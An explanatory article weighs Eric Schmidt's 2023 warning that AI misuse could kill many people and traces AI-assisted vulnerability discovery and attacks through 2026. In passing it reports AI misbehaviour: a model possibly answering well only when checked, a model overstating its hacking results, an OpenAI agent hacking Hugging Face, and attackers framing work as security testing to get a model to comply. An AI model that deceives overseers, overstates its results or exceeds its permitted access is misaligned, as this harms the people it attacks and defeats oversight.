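# Eric Schmidt's 2023 warning that AI could harm or kill "many, many people"

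## What did Eric Schmidt say in May 2023, and what would make it true?

Eric Schmidt, chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, said at the Wall Street Journal's CEO Council Summit in London on 24 May 2023 that artificial intelligence posed an "existential risk", by which he meant that a great many people could be harmed or killed. He was worried about deliberate misuse. He said AI systems would soon find unknown flaws in software or discover new kinds of biology, and "evil people" might use those abilities to harm others.

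Schmidt had experience in both the technology industry and national security. He was executive chairman of Google, and then of its parent company Alphabet, until 2017. He later chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the government. Its 756-page report in 2021 urged the country to prepare for malicious uses of AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Eric Schmidt*. In 2022 he joined a second national commission, on biotechnology. He also invested in AI companies, as he noted in a written statement to the US Senate later in 2023, *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*.

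The talk came six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI to a mass public. People knew these systems mainly as fluent but unreliable writers. The week after the talk, Information Age reported that a US lawyer had admitted to using ChatGPT for research and had given a court several "bogus" cases. Google's rival chatbot, Bard, had made a factual error in its first demonstration, as Verdict recalled. But talk of catastrophe had already reached governments. On the day Schmidt spoke, the British prime minister and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met to discuss risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023).

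### The words

Press reports of Schmidt's remarks differ in small details that don't change the meaning. Business Insider's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt says AI poses an 'existential risk'* (2023) has the fullest version of the central sentence: "existential risk is defined as many, many, many, many people harmed or killed". Information Age printed three "many"s, and the familiar "many, many people" was shortened for a headline. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence poses 'existential risk' and could kill many people* put the talk on Tuesday, but most other reports put it on Wednesday, which was 24 May.

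Schmidt then spoke of "scenarios not today but reasonably soon" in which AI systems could "find zero-day exploits" in software, or make discoveries that amounted to "new kinds of biology". Android Authority's *People could be 'harmed or killed' by AI without action* (2023) quotes his next sentence as "this is fiction today, but its reasoning is likely to be true". This most naturally means that no system could yet do these things, but that the argument for expecting one was sound. Schmidt had gone further two months earlier. In a March interview, PBS's *Fmr. Google CEO Eric Schmidt on the AI Revolution* (2023), he said AI systems already seemed able to mount cyberattacks and to "understand where the vulnerabilities are".

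He ended by saying that "when that happens, we want to be ready", so that these abilities are not "misused by evil people". Misuse here means people deliberately using an AI system to do harm, which excludes harm from an AI acting on its own. Schmidt knew of that second worry, and had told PBS that a model might learn to give the approved answer only while somebody was checking, but he doesn't mention it in the London quotations. An AI system escaping its developers' control would be alarming, but it would not be evidence for or against this warning.

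Schmidt compared AI with nuclear weapons to explain why its misuse would be hard to prevent. A bomb needs enriched uranium, which is scarce, and Information Age quoted him as saying, "We are alive today because it was really hard to get that." He argued that AI has no such bottleneck because a thief can carry it off on a hard disk or a USB stick, according to The Asia Business Daily, which cited The Telegraph.

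The comparison is reasonable but leaves out two constraints. The first is that training a leading model takes a great deal of money and hardware. That constraint may not last, since Schmidt said in the Senate statement that cheaper models, many of them free to download, were only eighteen months to two years behind the best. The second is that instructions for making a pathogen are as easy to copy as any other file, but the laboratory, materials and practical skill needed to follow them are not.

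Schmidt had little to offer on how to respond to these risks. He called regulation a "broader question for society" and thought the United States was unlikely to create a new agency for AI, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Former Google CEO Calls AI An 'Existential Risk'*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the Senate for such an agency earlier that month. Nine days before the London talk, Schmidt had argued that governments lacked the expertise to regulate AI and should leave regulation to the industry, as Hetzner (2023) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*.

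Nor was the talk gloomy throughout. Schmidt played down the fear of mass unemployment and predicted "too many jobs and not enough people" for at least thirty years, in the account that Bove (2023) gave in *Society's refusal to have enough babies is what will save it*. (Android Authority listed job losses among his worries, which is hard to square with that quotation.)

### Zero-days and "new kinds of biology"

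A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security. Usually, a researcher finds one and tells the maker, the maker writes a fix, and users install it, often late. A zero-day is a vulnerability the maker doesn't yet know about. The maker has had zero days to work on it, so no fix exists, and even a user who installs every update is exposed. An exploit is the code or technique that uses a vulnerability to attack a system.

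Reporters blurred these terms. The Washington Examiner explained zero-day exploits as "gaps in cybersecurity", which describes the flaw, while The Asia Business Daily described attacks that follow the discovery of a flaw. Schmidt's own phrase, to "find" exploits, also conflates flaws with exploits. The distinction matters for any test of the warning, because building an exploit that works against a defended system is a separate task from spotting a flaw. An attacker who wants to hurt people must then reach something whose failure can hurt them, such as a hospital network or a power grid.

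Defenders also want to find zero-days, since they can't fix a flaw until someone finds it. In *'Existential risk': Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt issues a strong warning against AI*, the journalist D'Cruze (2023) took Schmidt's remark as entirely positive, listing the discovery of zero-days and of new biology among the technology's "potential benefits". This is a fair reading of Schmidt's words, but probably not what he meant.

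"New kinds of biology" is vaguer still. It could mean a previously unknown enzyme, or a protein that no living thing makes and that turns out to be a useful drug. It could also mean knowledge useful to both vaccine designers and weapon makers, such as which mutations let a virus spread more easily between people, or it could mean a new pathogen. Only the last two meanings would support a warning about mass death.

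The PBS interview suggests that Schmidt had harmful discoveries in mind, though the London phrase, taken literally, also covers many that nobody fears. "The biggest short-term concern is actually biological warfare", he said there, and he described a group, which he did not name, that had run a program for making helpful viruses in reverse to produce terrible ones. He also said that AI models without safeguards had shown a dangerous side, and gave the example of a request to build a copy of the 1918 influenza virus. The literal London phrase leaves out this danger, one of those he feared most, because the virus is more than a century old and an AI system that helped somebody recreate it would have discovered no new biology. Such a system could still contribute to a very large number of deaths.

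### Existential or catastrophic?

Schmidt said that existential risk "is defined as" many people harmed or killed, but researchers who study such risks define it differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the concept, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Philosophers still argue about the details. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves considers whether a definition should refer to the human species or to intelligent life more broadly, and whether it should mention Earth, given that humanity's successors might live elsewhere. But these arguments all concern the loss of a future, which can't be determined from a death toll alone.

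Each definition may cover events that the other does not. Bostrom did not count even a world war with conventional weapons as existential, because humanity could recover from it, but such a war would obviously meet Schmidt's definition. A worldwide tyranny that never ended might count as existential for Bostrom even if it killed few people, while under Schmidt's wording it would depend on how many people the tyranny hurt.

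A better fit is global catastrophic risk, which Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* describes as a risk with the potential "to wreak death and destruction on a global scale". The category includes events that humanity would survive, but researchers disagree about how many deaths it requires. *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) collects several thresholds: a tenth of humanity, a quarter of humanity, and a much lower and looser range of 10,000 to 10 million deaths. With about eight billion people alive in 2023, the first two are roughly 800 million and two billion deaths. An attack that killed ten million people would therefore meet the loose standard but fall far short of the other two, and more than 99.8% of humanity would survive it.

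Even these thresholds don't fit Schmidt's words exactly, because he set no minimum and did not say that the harm had to be worldwide. An attack that killed 5,000 people in one city would fall below all of them, yet most listeners would consider that "many, many" deaths. Still, nothing in the quoted remarks points to extinction, and it would be unfair to hold Schmidt to that claim because he borrowed the word "existential".

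### Four claims

The warning is easier to test in parts. It contains four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | What would confirm it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds zero-days | An AI system finds serious flaws in widely used software, and the makers confirm that they did not know of them | Years of effort turn up only known or trivial flaws, or human experts do the real finding |
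| AI discovers new biology | Laboratory tests bear out a mechanism, molecule or organism that an AI system proposed and nobody had described | AI proposals restate published work or fail in the laboratory |
| Malicious people misuse these abilities | Investigators trace a real attack, or a serious attempt at one, to people who relied on AI for the flaw or the biology | Attackers have access to capable systems and keep to older methods, or safeguards stop them |
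| Many people are harmed or killed | Large numbers of people suffer or die in attacks that would have failed, or done much less, without AI | Misuse becomes common and the toll stays small |

Schmidt joined zero-days and biology with an "or", so either could be the route to disaster, but the other steps are all necessary. Proof that AI can find zero-days would therefore confirm an important part of the warning without showing whether anyone would die.

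The evidence also gets worse further down the table. A software company can check a reported flaw, often quickly, and a laboratory can test a protein. Misuse is harder to see because attackers hide their tools and governments keep some of what they learn secret, so a shortage of known cases is weak evidence that there are none. Judging AI's role in a known case also requires estimating uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than with the other resources they have, such as the internet. If a hacker who used a chatbot would have broken into the same hospital with last year's tools, the AI made little difference to the patients.

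### Why the warning is hard to score

Schmidt gave no date or probability. "Reasonably soon" could mean two years or fifteen, so a decade without such harm would not strictly prove him wrong. He called the reasoning "likely to be true", but it is unclear whether that reasoning covered the deaths or only what AI would be able to do.

Schmidt gave no number of victims, and the phrase "harmed or killed" makes his claim even harder to test. Criminals who steal the medical records of fifty million people have harmed fifty million people. If the claim is read literally, one such theft would be enough, which makes the claim nearly certain to come true and hardly worth making. His audience in London is unlikely to have understood him that way. Deaths should be counted separately from stolen data and lost money, because otherwise almost any large cyberattack will seem to confirm the warning.

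Schmidt's conditional wording, "When that happens, we want to be ready", is advice as much as a forecast. If nobody dies, he can say that governments' and companies' preparation worked or, if they did nothing, that the time has not yet come. His warning would be easier to test if it gave a probability and a deadline, as in "a one in ten chance that an AI-assisted attack kills a million people before 2030". One outcome could not prove such a forecast right or wrong, but anyone could score it alongside the forecaster's other predictions, and people who disagreed could propose a different figure.

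Schmidt's claim about capabilities is easier to check. In May 2023 he said that AI could not yet find zero-days but soon would, and software makers can say whether it has.

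## How was the warning received, and has Schmidt kept to it?

Reporters treated Schmidt's remarks as another warning from a famous technologist, and hardly anyone they quoted responded to him directly. Schmidt has repeated the warning about misuse several times since, most fully in January 2024. He has also warned about AI systems acting on their own, a danger he didn't mention in London, and he now wants more from governments than he did in 2023.

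### The response in 2023

Information Age called Schmidt the "latest in several high-profile tech figures" to warn about AI, and the Washington Examiner described him similarly. Benzinga's *Former Google CEO Echoes Musk And Hinton's Dire Warnings On AI* grouped him with Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI.

These people had different worries. Hinton feared systems that could think for themselves. Altman had just told the Senate that he was nervous about AI manipulating people one at a time. Schmidt was worried that AI would give murderers better tools. Musk and Schmidt also openly disagreed about what to do.

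One person, Brian Mullins, chief executive of the AI company Mind Foundry, did reply. He told Verdict that the "level of hyperbole" about AI was producing "irrational and unproductive discourse" that would not solve real problems. Mullins was objecting to the tone. He did not dispute that AI would find unknown software flaws or that somebody might use it to kill, so his quoted answer does not help a reader judge whether Schmidt was right. Many other people criticised talk of AI catastrophe that spring, but they were disputing the general idea rather than responding to Schmidt.

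A much better-known warning followed on 30 May, six days after the talk. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Altman, Bill Gates and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. So did Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, who had sat on Schmidt's national AI commission.

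Schmidt's name is not among the roughly 190 signatories that the page displayed in 2024. He may still have signed, because the page did not display every signatory, but famous names appeared near the top and his would probably have been there too. Not signing wouldn't prove that he disagreed, since he may not have seen the text in time.

The sentence would have committed Schmidt to more than he had said in London, where he spoke of many deaths but not of extinction. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made a similar distinction in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, where he listed "malicious use" among the immediate risks and treated the threat to human existence as a further one.

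### Could he fear mass deaths and oppose a pause?

In March 2023 more than 1,000 people, including Musk, signed an open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Schmidt refused to support it because a pause would "simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*). But in the same interview he said that the concerns about AI "could be understated", and that companies might "rush to release without knowing what we're doing".

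Someone can consistently believe that AI may kill a great many people and that a six-month American pause would do little to prevent it. If the danger is misuse, it depends on who gets hold of a capable system and how good everyone else's defences are by then. An American pause would not have stopped a Chinese laboratory. It would have postponed the danger by six months at most, unless somebody used the time well, and it would also have delayed the systems that defenders need to find flaws before attackers do.

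The argument is weakest on China, because it holds only if losing part of the American lead is more dangerous than continuing at full speed, and Schmidt gave no reason to think so in the remarks Prakash quotes. Every competitor in a race can also say that stopping would only help the others, and that reasoning leads companies into the "race to the bottom" that Schmidt said he feared.

His view of regulation is harder to reconcile with the warning. On NBC's *Meet the Press* on 14 May he said that early government rules tend to be too restrictive and that he would rather have "an agreement among the key players", as Hetzner reported. Such an agreement might stop the leading companies from cutting corners, but it would not bind anyone who stayed outside it. Ten days later Schmidt warned about such outsiders. His comparison with uranium also suggests a role for governments, because it is mainly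 governments that keep uranium out of the wrong hands.

In his defence, Schmidt did not want governments to stay out for good. He told NBC that he wanted "international agreement" on the worst uses of AI, which would be worth little without governments. He objected in April that few officials "understand this stuff", so a quick response would be "clumsy". That was a fair description of most governments in 2023. But it is a reason to hire people who do understand AI, and since Schmidt expected the danger "reasonably soon", he should have wanted that done quickly. Opposing the pause was consistent with his warning, but leaving the rules to the companies was consistent with it only briefly, if at all.

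### Does Schmidt stand to gain?

Critics of the AI industry often say that its leaders talk up the dangers to make their products sound powerful and worth buying. Gizmodo's *Eric Schmidt Says AI Is Becoming Dangerously Powerful* made this charge against Schmidt in December 2024, after he had given a round of television interviews. The article argued that he was warning about AI while his company White Stork supplied Ukraine with AI-powered drones.

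*How Google's former CEO Eric Schmidt helped write A.I. laws in Washington* (Javers, 2022) reports that during his time as chair of the national AI commission, Schmidt and organisations linked to him invested in AI companies more than 50 times. The commission recommended $40 billion of federal spending on AI, and Congress passed some of its draft language word for word. Walter Shaub, a former director of the US Office of Government Ethics, called the investments "absolutely a conflict of interest", though a legal one. Javers found no indication that Schmidt broke any rule, and a spokesperson said he had complied with all of them. People close to Schmidt said he had disclosed the investments to the government, in a filing the public could not see.

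Schmidt's AI holdings kept growing. By September 2023 his venture funds, and others in which he had a stake, had invested in at least 57 AI startups, seven of which had won government contracts or support, according to Bloomberg findings summarised in PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy*. Winters (2022) noted in *Playing Both Sides* that he was an early investor in Rebellion Defense, which develops AI to sell to the military. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry While Warning U.S* lists a $17 million investment in China by his foundation in 2019 among his ties to the country's AI industry, which he was describing as a threat.

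Schmidt also pays for research on making AI safe. Schmidt Sciences, the non-profit he founded with his wife, Wendy, announced grants to 27 projects in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). The recipients included Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI. A further call followed in 2026. Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* lists its first aim as explaining why AI systems learn goals their makers did not intend, which is a different problem from a terrorist with a virus. The $10 million is less than 0.04% of the $27 billion fortune that PYMNTS reported, but it funds only one of his programmes, so it is poor evidence of his sincerity either way.

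Schmidt's financial interests do not make his claims false. If an AI system finds an unknown flaw in a web browser, the flaw exists whatever he owns. His interests matter where listeners have to rely on his judgement, as they did when he said that the danger would come "reasonably soon", and they matter most for his remedies. An investor in American AI and defence companies would benefit from having no pause, from rules that the companies write themselves, and from more federal money for AI. It is much less obvious that such an investor gains from telling a room of chief executives that AI could kill a great many people, since this invites the regulation Schmidt had been arguing against.

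### What Schmidt has said since

Within six months, Schmidt's account of the danger widened to include harm that doesn't require evil people. At Harvard in October 2023, he was still developing the point about uranium, and said that cheaper training would create a "proliferation problem" of systems that "will not be manageable", according to The Harvard Crimson (2023). On 28 November, he told a conference in Washington that the danger arrives when a computer can "start to make its own decisions to do things", such as discovering how to get access to weapons.

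He also gave dates for the first time. Axios (2023) reported him as saying that AI could endanger humanity within five to ten years (late 2028 to late 2033) and that the safeguards companies build into their products "aren't enough". He added that some experts expect AI to make its own decisions in only two to four years. He proposed an international panel of experts to advise governments, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. This is a modest answer to a danger that close, because the climate panel assesses research and has no enforcement power. Schmidt pointed out that the world took 18 years after Hiroshima to agree on a nuclear test ban and "we don't have that kind of time today".

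Schmidt returned to the danger of misuse on 24 January 2024, when he spoke at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. According to NTI's Patricia Jaworek, he described an AI system that someone sets to look for vulnerabilities and that keeps attacking until it gets in. He also feared that malicious people would use freely available models to make deadly pathogens. This repeated his London warning in more detail. NTI quoted him as being "quite convinced" that the next decade would bring "the possibility of extreme risk events". That implies a rough deadline of early 2034, but the prediction is hard to check because such a possibility could arise and pass unnoticed.

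He proposed countering cyberattacks with defensive AI and a way to disconnect completely from the internet. He also wanted a "no-surprise" treaty, under which nobody would test dangerous systems in secret, and said that humans must keep the final decision over nuclear weapons and drones. Three months earlier at Harvard, he had said that in a war fought with AI "we don't have time for human in the loop". His remarks about human control conflict if both are read as advice, but at Harvard he may have been describing the pressure of such a war, and later the safeguard against it.

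*Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve* (Confino, 2024) reports that in December 2024 Schmidt told ABC News that once an AI system can improve itself, people should "seriously think about unplugging it", and that somebody had better have a hand on the plug. He also said that "Government has a role" and that technologists should not make these decisions alone, a view he credited to the late Henry Kissinger, his co-author on two books. He named no particular law, but this position differs greatly from the one he took in April 2023, when he favored letting the industry "get its act together".

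In February 2025, Schmidt was more specific about the "evil people" he had mentioned in his London talk. He told the BBC that he was always worried about an "Osama bin Laden scenario", in which a "truly evil person" takes over some part of modern life and uses it to harm innocent people. He mentioned biological attack, and added North Korea, Iran "or even Russia" as possible culprits. According to AI News (2025), he now wanted governments to watch AI companies closely, and he backed American limits on the export of advanced chips. He still disliked heavy regulation, and predicted that it would cause Europe to miss out on the AI revolution.

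A month later he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Hendrycks, whose organisation had published the extinction statement, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They warned that a crash programme to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), modelled on the Manhattan Project, could backfire, and proposed deterrence, transparency and international cooperation instead, Fortune (2025) reported. Schmidt's main worry about slowing down in 2023 had been that China would catch up, but he was now warning that the race itself could be dangerous.

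At the Sifted Summit in October 2025, an interviewer asked Schmidt whether AI was more destructive than nuclear weapons. He replied that people can hack models, "closed or open", to remove their safeguards, and that a model might have learned in training how to kill someone (Mousicos, 2025, *Former Google CEO Warns About AI Hacking Vulnerabilities*). In January 2024 he had focused on open models, which anyone can download and alter. If closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, can also lose their safeguards, withholding a model from download only partly solves the problem. At the summit he also called AI "underhyped".

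In 2026 his public remarks turned more towards the economy and the speed of progress. In an interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed in March, he discussed self-improving AI and a shift to autonomous agents within the next few years. In July he and more than 200 economists and technology leaders signed an open letter warning of "large-scale job displacement" (Sunil, 2026, *Nobel Prize winners, former Google CEO sound alarm on AI*). By October he was predicting that AI could eliminate thousands of jobs held by "glue people", who coordinate the work of others, according to Fore (2026) in *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks*. This is a bigger reversal than anything he has said about mass deaths, because in London he expected a shortage of workers rather than jobs.

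In November 2026, as American voters were turning against data centres, Schmidt complained that the industry talks about "all the negatives" of AI and neglects the positives, as reported in TechRadar's *‘Our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits'*. The complaint is odd, because he had spent three years giving some of the most alarming warnings himself. It doesn't retract them, but it counts against the theory that he issued them to promote AI, since he evidently thinks that such warnings hurt the industry's marketing.

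## Has AI found unknown software flaws, and have attackers used it to do so?

Defenders have been using AI to find unknown flaws in widely used software since 2024, so the first part of Schmidt's forecast came true within about a year and a half. Attackers took longer. In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. In November Amazon reported a clearer case, in which AI agents found a flaw and then broke in through it. (An AI agent is a system that carries out a task of many steps, using tools, with little human direction.)

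### How AI finds flaws

Software makers have long used automated tools to find flaws. One kind, the fuzzer, feeds a program malformed input to try to make it crash. Another kind scans the code for patterns known to be dangerous. These tools catch many memory errors, but they tend to miss logic errors, where the program runs smoothly but does the wrong thing. For example, a login page might ask for a password and then a code from the user's phone, but make an exception for one type of visitor that anyone can pose as. A fuzzer can miss this flaw because the program never crashes, and a scanner can miss it because no single line looks suspicious.

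A language model is more likely to notice, because it has learned from vast amounts of code and the explanations people write alongside it. It can often work out what the programmer was trying to do and spot that the exception defeats the purpose. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes this as "effectively reading the developer's intent". The group adds that models still struggle with the complicated permission rules of large organisations.

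AI's first finds were modest. In a US government contest in August 2024, a team's AI system found a minor flaw in SQLite, a small database that runs inside most phones and web browsers. That October, Big Sleep, an agent built by Google's security researchers and Google DeepMind, found a more serious memory error in the same program. Fuzzers had missed it, and SQLite's developers did not know about it until Google told them. The developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release, so ordinary users were never exposed.

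In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected companies and other defenders, so that they could start fixing flaws before attackers had a similar model. Outsiders could check only a few of the flaws at the time, because Anthropic could not safely publish those that nobody had fixed.

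In October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs most of the world's websites, announced two critical flaws that could let an attacker take over the computer behind a site. Several groups had found them with an OpenAI model, according to *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The maintainers planned to release the fix on 21 October, but it got out more than six hours early. The forum 4chan stopped accepting posts while it waited, and the Internet Archive went offline for a time. The US National Security Agency (NSA) told organisations to install the fix immediately or disconnect, according to *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (Goldstein, 2026).

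The PHP case shows how easy the search has become. Dan Lorenc, who helped to test the fixes, said that his team had used a leading model and a prompt of only a few words to find the same bug. He already knew that something was wrong in PHP, which narrowed the search considerably. AI may not have been the first to find the bug. By one account that Mowshowitz cites, it was 14 years old and somebody had spotted it in 2024, but nobody thought it important. If so, AI's contribution was partly to recognise how dangerous it was.

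Amazon reported attacks through PHP from 17 October, four days before the announcement, so attackers knew about the flaw before the public did. Nothing in Mowshowitz's account shows whether they used AI to find it.

### What attackers have done with it

In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November it reported that a group had used the same tool in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers got the model to comply by describing the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in only for a handful of decisions.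 The group got into a small number of its targets and took data.

Anthropic could see how the attackers had used its model, so it had better evidence than investigators usually get. But it named no victims and published few of the technical traces outsiders would need to check its account. It also said that the model's output had overstated its results, sometimes by listing login details that did not work. The campaign is good evidence that malicious people misuse AI, but it does little to show that they find zero-days with it, because the attackers relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools.

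On 11 May 2026, Google reported that several criminal groups had together planned a mass attack that relied on a zero-day. The targets were users of a popular system administration tool, which Google did not name, and the criminals' script could get past its second login check. The flaw was a logic error much like the invented one above, and Google had "high confidence" that the criminals had used an AI model both to find it and to turn it into an exploit.

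The evidence was the style of the script. It read like a textbook, with far more explanation than a criminal needs, and it included a severity score that the model had evidently made up. This is persuasive evidence that a model wrote the script, but much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have spotted the mistake and then asked a chatbot for the code. The exploit was also less powerful than "zero-day" suggests, because an attacker needed a valid username and password to use it. Google warned the tool's maker and thought it "may have prevented" the attack, so there may have been no victims.

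By late summer attackers were using AI on a larger scale. In August somebody exploited two zero-days in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. Four days after the flaws became public, a second campaign hit hundreds of organisations with exploits that investigators believe an AI model helped to build (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). ITPro describes another case, in which a criminal used a coding chatbot and a set of agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours. Even so, Google said in September that it had not yet seen attackers use a fully automatic system against real targets.

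Google said it had seen a fully automated AI cyberattack on 16 November. The attacker had left the system on a publicly accessible server, alongside stolen data. The choice of victims suggested a particular interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that comments in Russian pointed to a Russian-speaking operator, but that Google named no group or government. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee said the attack differed from the May case because AI now found the weakness, wrote the exploit and carried out the break-in.

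"No human" describes only the intrusion, since somebody built the system, connected it to several language models and started it. The system watched for security fixes to popular web software, worked out the flaw behind each fix, and attacked computers whose owners had not yet installed it, so it did not find zero-days. Google did not disclose how many break-ins succeeded. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, reports that Google also noted that some AI-written exploits failed and that such tools leave traces defenders can recognise.

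Schmidt may therefore have put too much weight on zero-days. Attackers can locate a flaw by studying its published fix, and Google suspects that criminals will find this more efficient than searching for unknown flaws. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat group, said attackers "are still going after known, unfixed issues", but much faster and on a larger scale. Installing updates promptly protects people against these attacks, though not against zero-days. But many organisations wait to see whether a fix breaks anything before they install it. Goldstein, a former Pentagon official, did this when he ran Chicago's computer systems, and he now thinks the delay is too risky for anyone.

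The best evidence that attackers find zero-days with AI is a September 2026 attack on a university server. Somebody used AI agents to attack the server, which ran MONAI Label, a free program that research teams use to mark up scans and train imaging models. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that within about eleven minutes the agents found an unknown flaw that let them write files to the server, and that they took full control in a later session. The program's maintainers have confirmed the flaw.

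The operator had left the agents' control panel online without a password, so Amazon's investigators could read the instructions and the record of what the agents did. They did not have to infer AI's involvement from the style of the code. A person chose the targets and the goal and left the method to the agents. Amazon tied the operation to China with moderate confidence but did not establish that a government was behind it.

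The known damage was small. Amazon confirmed that one server had been compromised and suspected that a second university network had been too. The program is a research tool, so taking it over is far less serious than tampering with a patient's treatment. But in late November, a month after repairing the source code, the maintainers had still not released a corrected version for users to install.

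The Swiss cases came closer to services that people depend on. In late November, Switzerland's cybersecurity agency confirmed the country's first attacks with AI agents. Four of the five succeeded. Three targeted operators of critical infrastructure, which includes electricity and drinking water suppliers, and two of these succeeded. No major disruption followed, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). The agency did not name the victims, and nobody knows who was responsible. It is also unclear how close the attackers came to causing danger, since breaking into a water company's office computers is very different from controlling its pumps.

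Other European agencies saw the same change. Italy's agency reported that AI agents had broken into a large number of systems within a few hours. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise in AI-assisted cyber attacks" since September. The weaknesses in the British cases were old ones, such as missing passwords and badly configured systems, and a competent hacker could have exploited them without AI. AI made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. This is a real help to attackers, but mostly it lets them carry out more of the attacks that people already knew how to do.

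### Do the totals show a surge?

Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026. The monthly figure was 11 earlier in 2026 and averaged eight in 2025. August is only one month, and the count does not separate flaws that AI found from those that people found.

Published vulnerabilities have risen far more in absolute terms. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* that the total for 2026 had passed 100,000 by 13 November, more than double the figure for all of 2025. There were 17,049 in October, nearly four times as many as in October 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, said that hunting with AI was "driving a majority of what we're seeing". He is probably right, given the timing, but the public records do not show how flaws were found. IBM counted a 578% rise across four large software suppliers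 but cautioned that its data did not establish the cause.

The number of flaws that need urgent repair, because attackers are known to be using them or are likely to use them soon, has hardly grown. Attackers evidently have little use for most of the extra vulnerabilities, or have not yet exploited them. Part of the increase is good news because defenders can fix a flaw once it is published, although each fix also gives new material to systems like the one Google found.

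Two figures for how quickly attackers exploit flaws differ widely, but could both be right. Nicole Perlroth, a cybersecurity writer, said that the mean time before attackers exploit a flaw had fallen to "negative seven days", meaning a week before a fix exists. VulnCheck's median for the first half of 2026 was 80 days after publication, down from 120 in 2025. A few flaws that attackers had used secretly for months would lower the mean, while the median describes the typical case. Both figures point to less time for repairs, but the typical organisation still has weeks.

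### The November outages

For six days in November 2026, many Americans thought the large attack had arrived. Microsoft 365 was down for nearly 24 hours. The Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours, and airlines cancelled over 9,100 flights that Friday. Customers of Chase and Wells Fargo could not access their money, and the NSA's classified network went down. Perlroth called the period the "vulnpocalypse".

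On present evidence, none of these failures was an attack. Microsoft traced its failure to a bug in an update from July. The transport secretary blamed a contractor who was replacing copper wiring with fibre. The NSA cited routine maintenance, and Chase cited a "technical issue". On 18 November the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said there was "zero evidence whatsoever" that the failures were connected. Fortune had blamed "rogue AI" in a headline the day before, but no company or agency that suffered an outage has done so. These are the organisations' own explanations, and Chase's gives little detail, so an investigation could still show that one of them is wrong.

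AI may have contributed indirectly. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that technical teams are rushing to install fixes for flaws that AI has uncovered, and that some of those fixes have caused failures. Rubio described the same mechanism. It cannot explain the rewiring at the aviation agency, and it involves no malice, so it does not support Schmidt's warning. But it suggests that defending against AI-assisted attacks can disrupt services on a larger scale than the confirmed attacks have so far.

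### The harm so far

Victims have mostly lost data and control of their computers, and some of the British attacks temporarily took online services down. Criminals have also broken into companies' cloud accounts to run AI systems at the owners' expense. Google found bills of more than $100,000 in one day and up to $1 million in total, according to Matthews. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This kind of harm needs no "evil people", since the hack did not appear to be aimed at specific targets, according to Otto.

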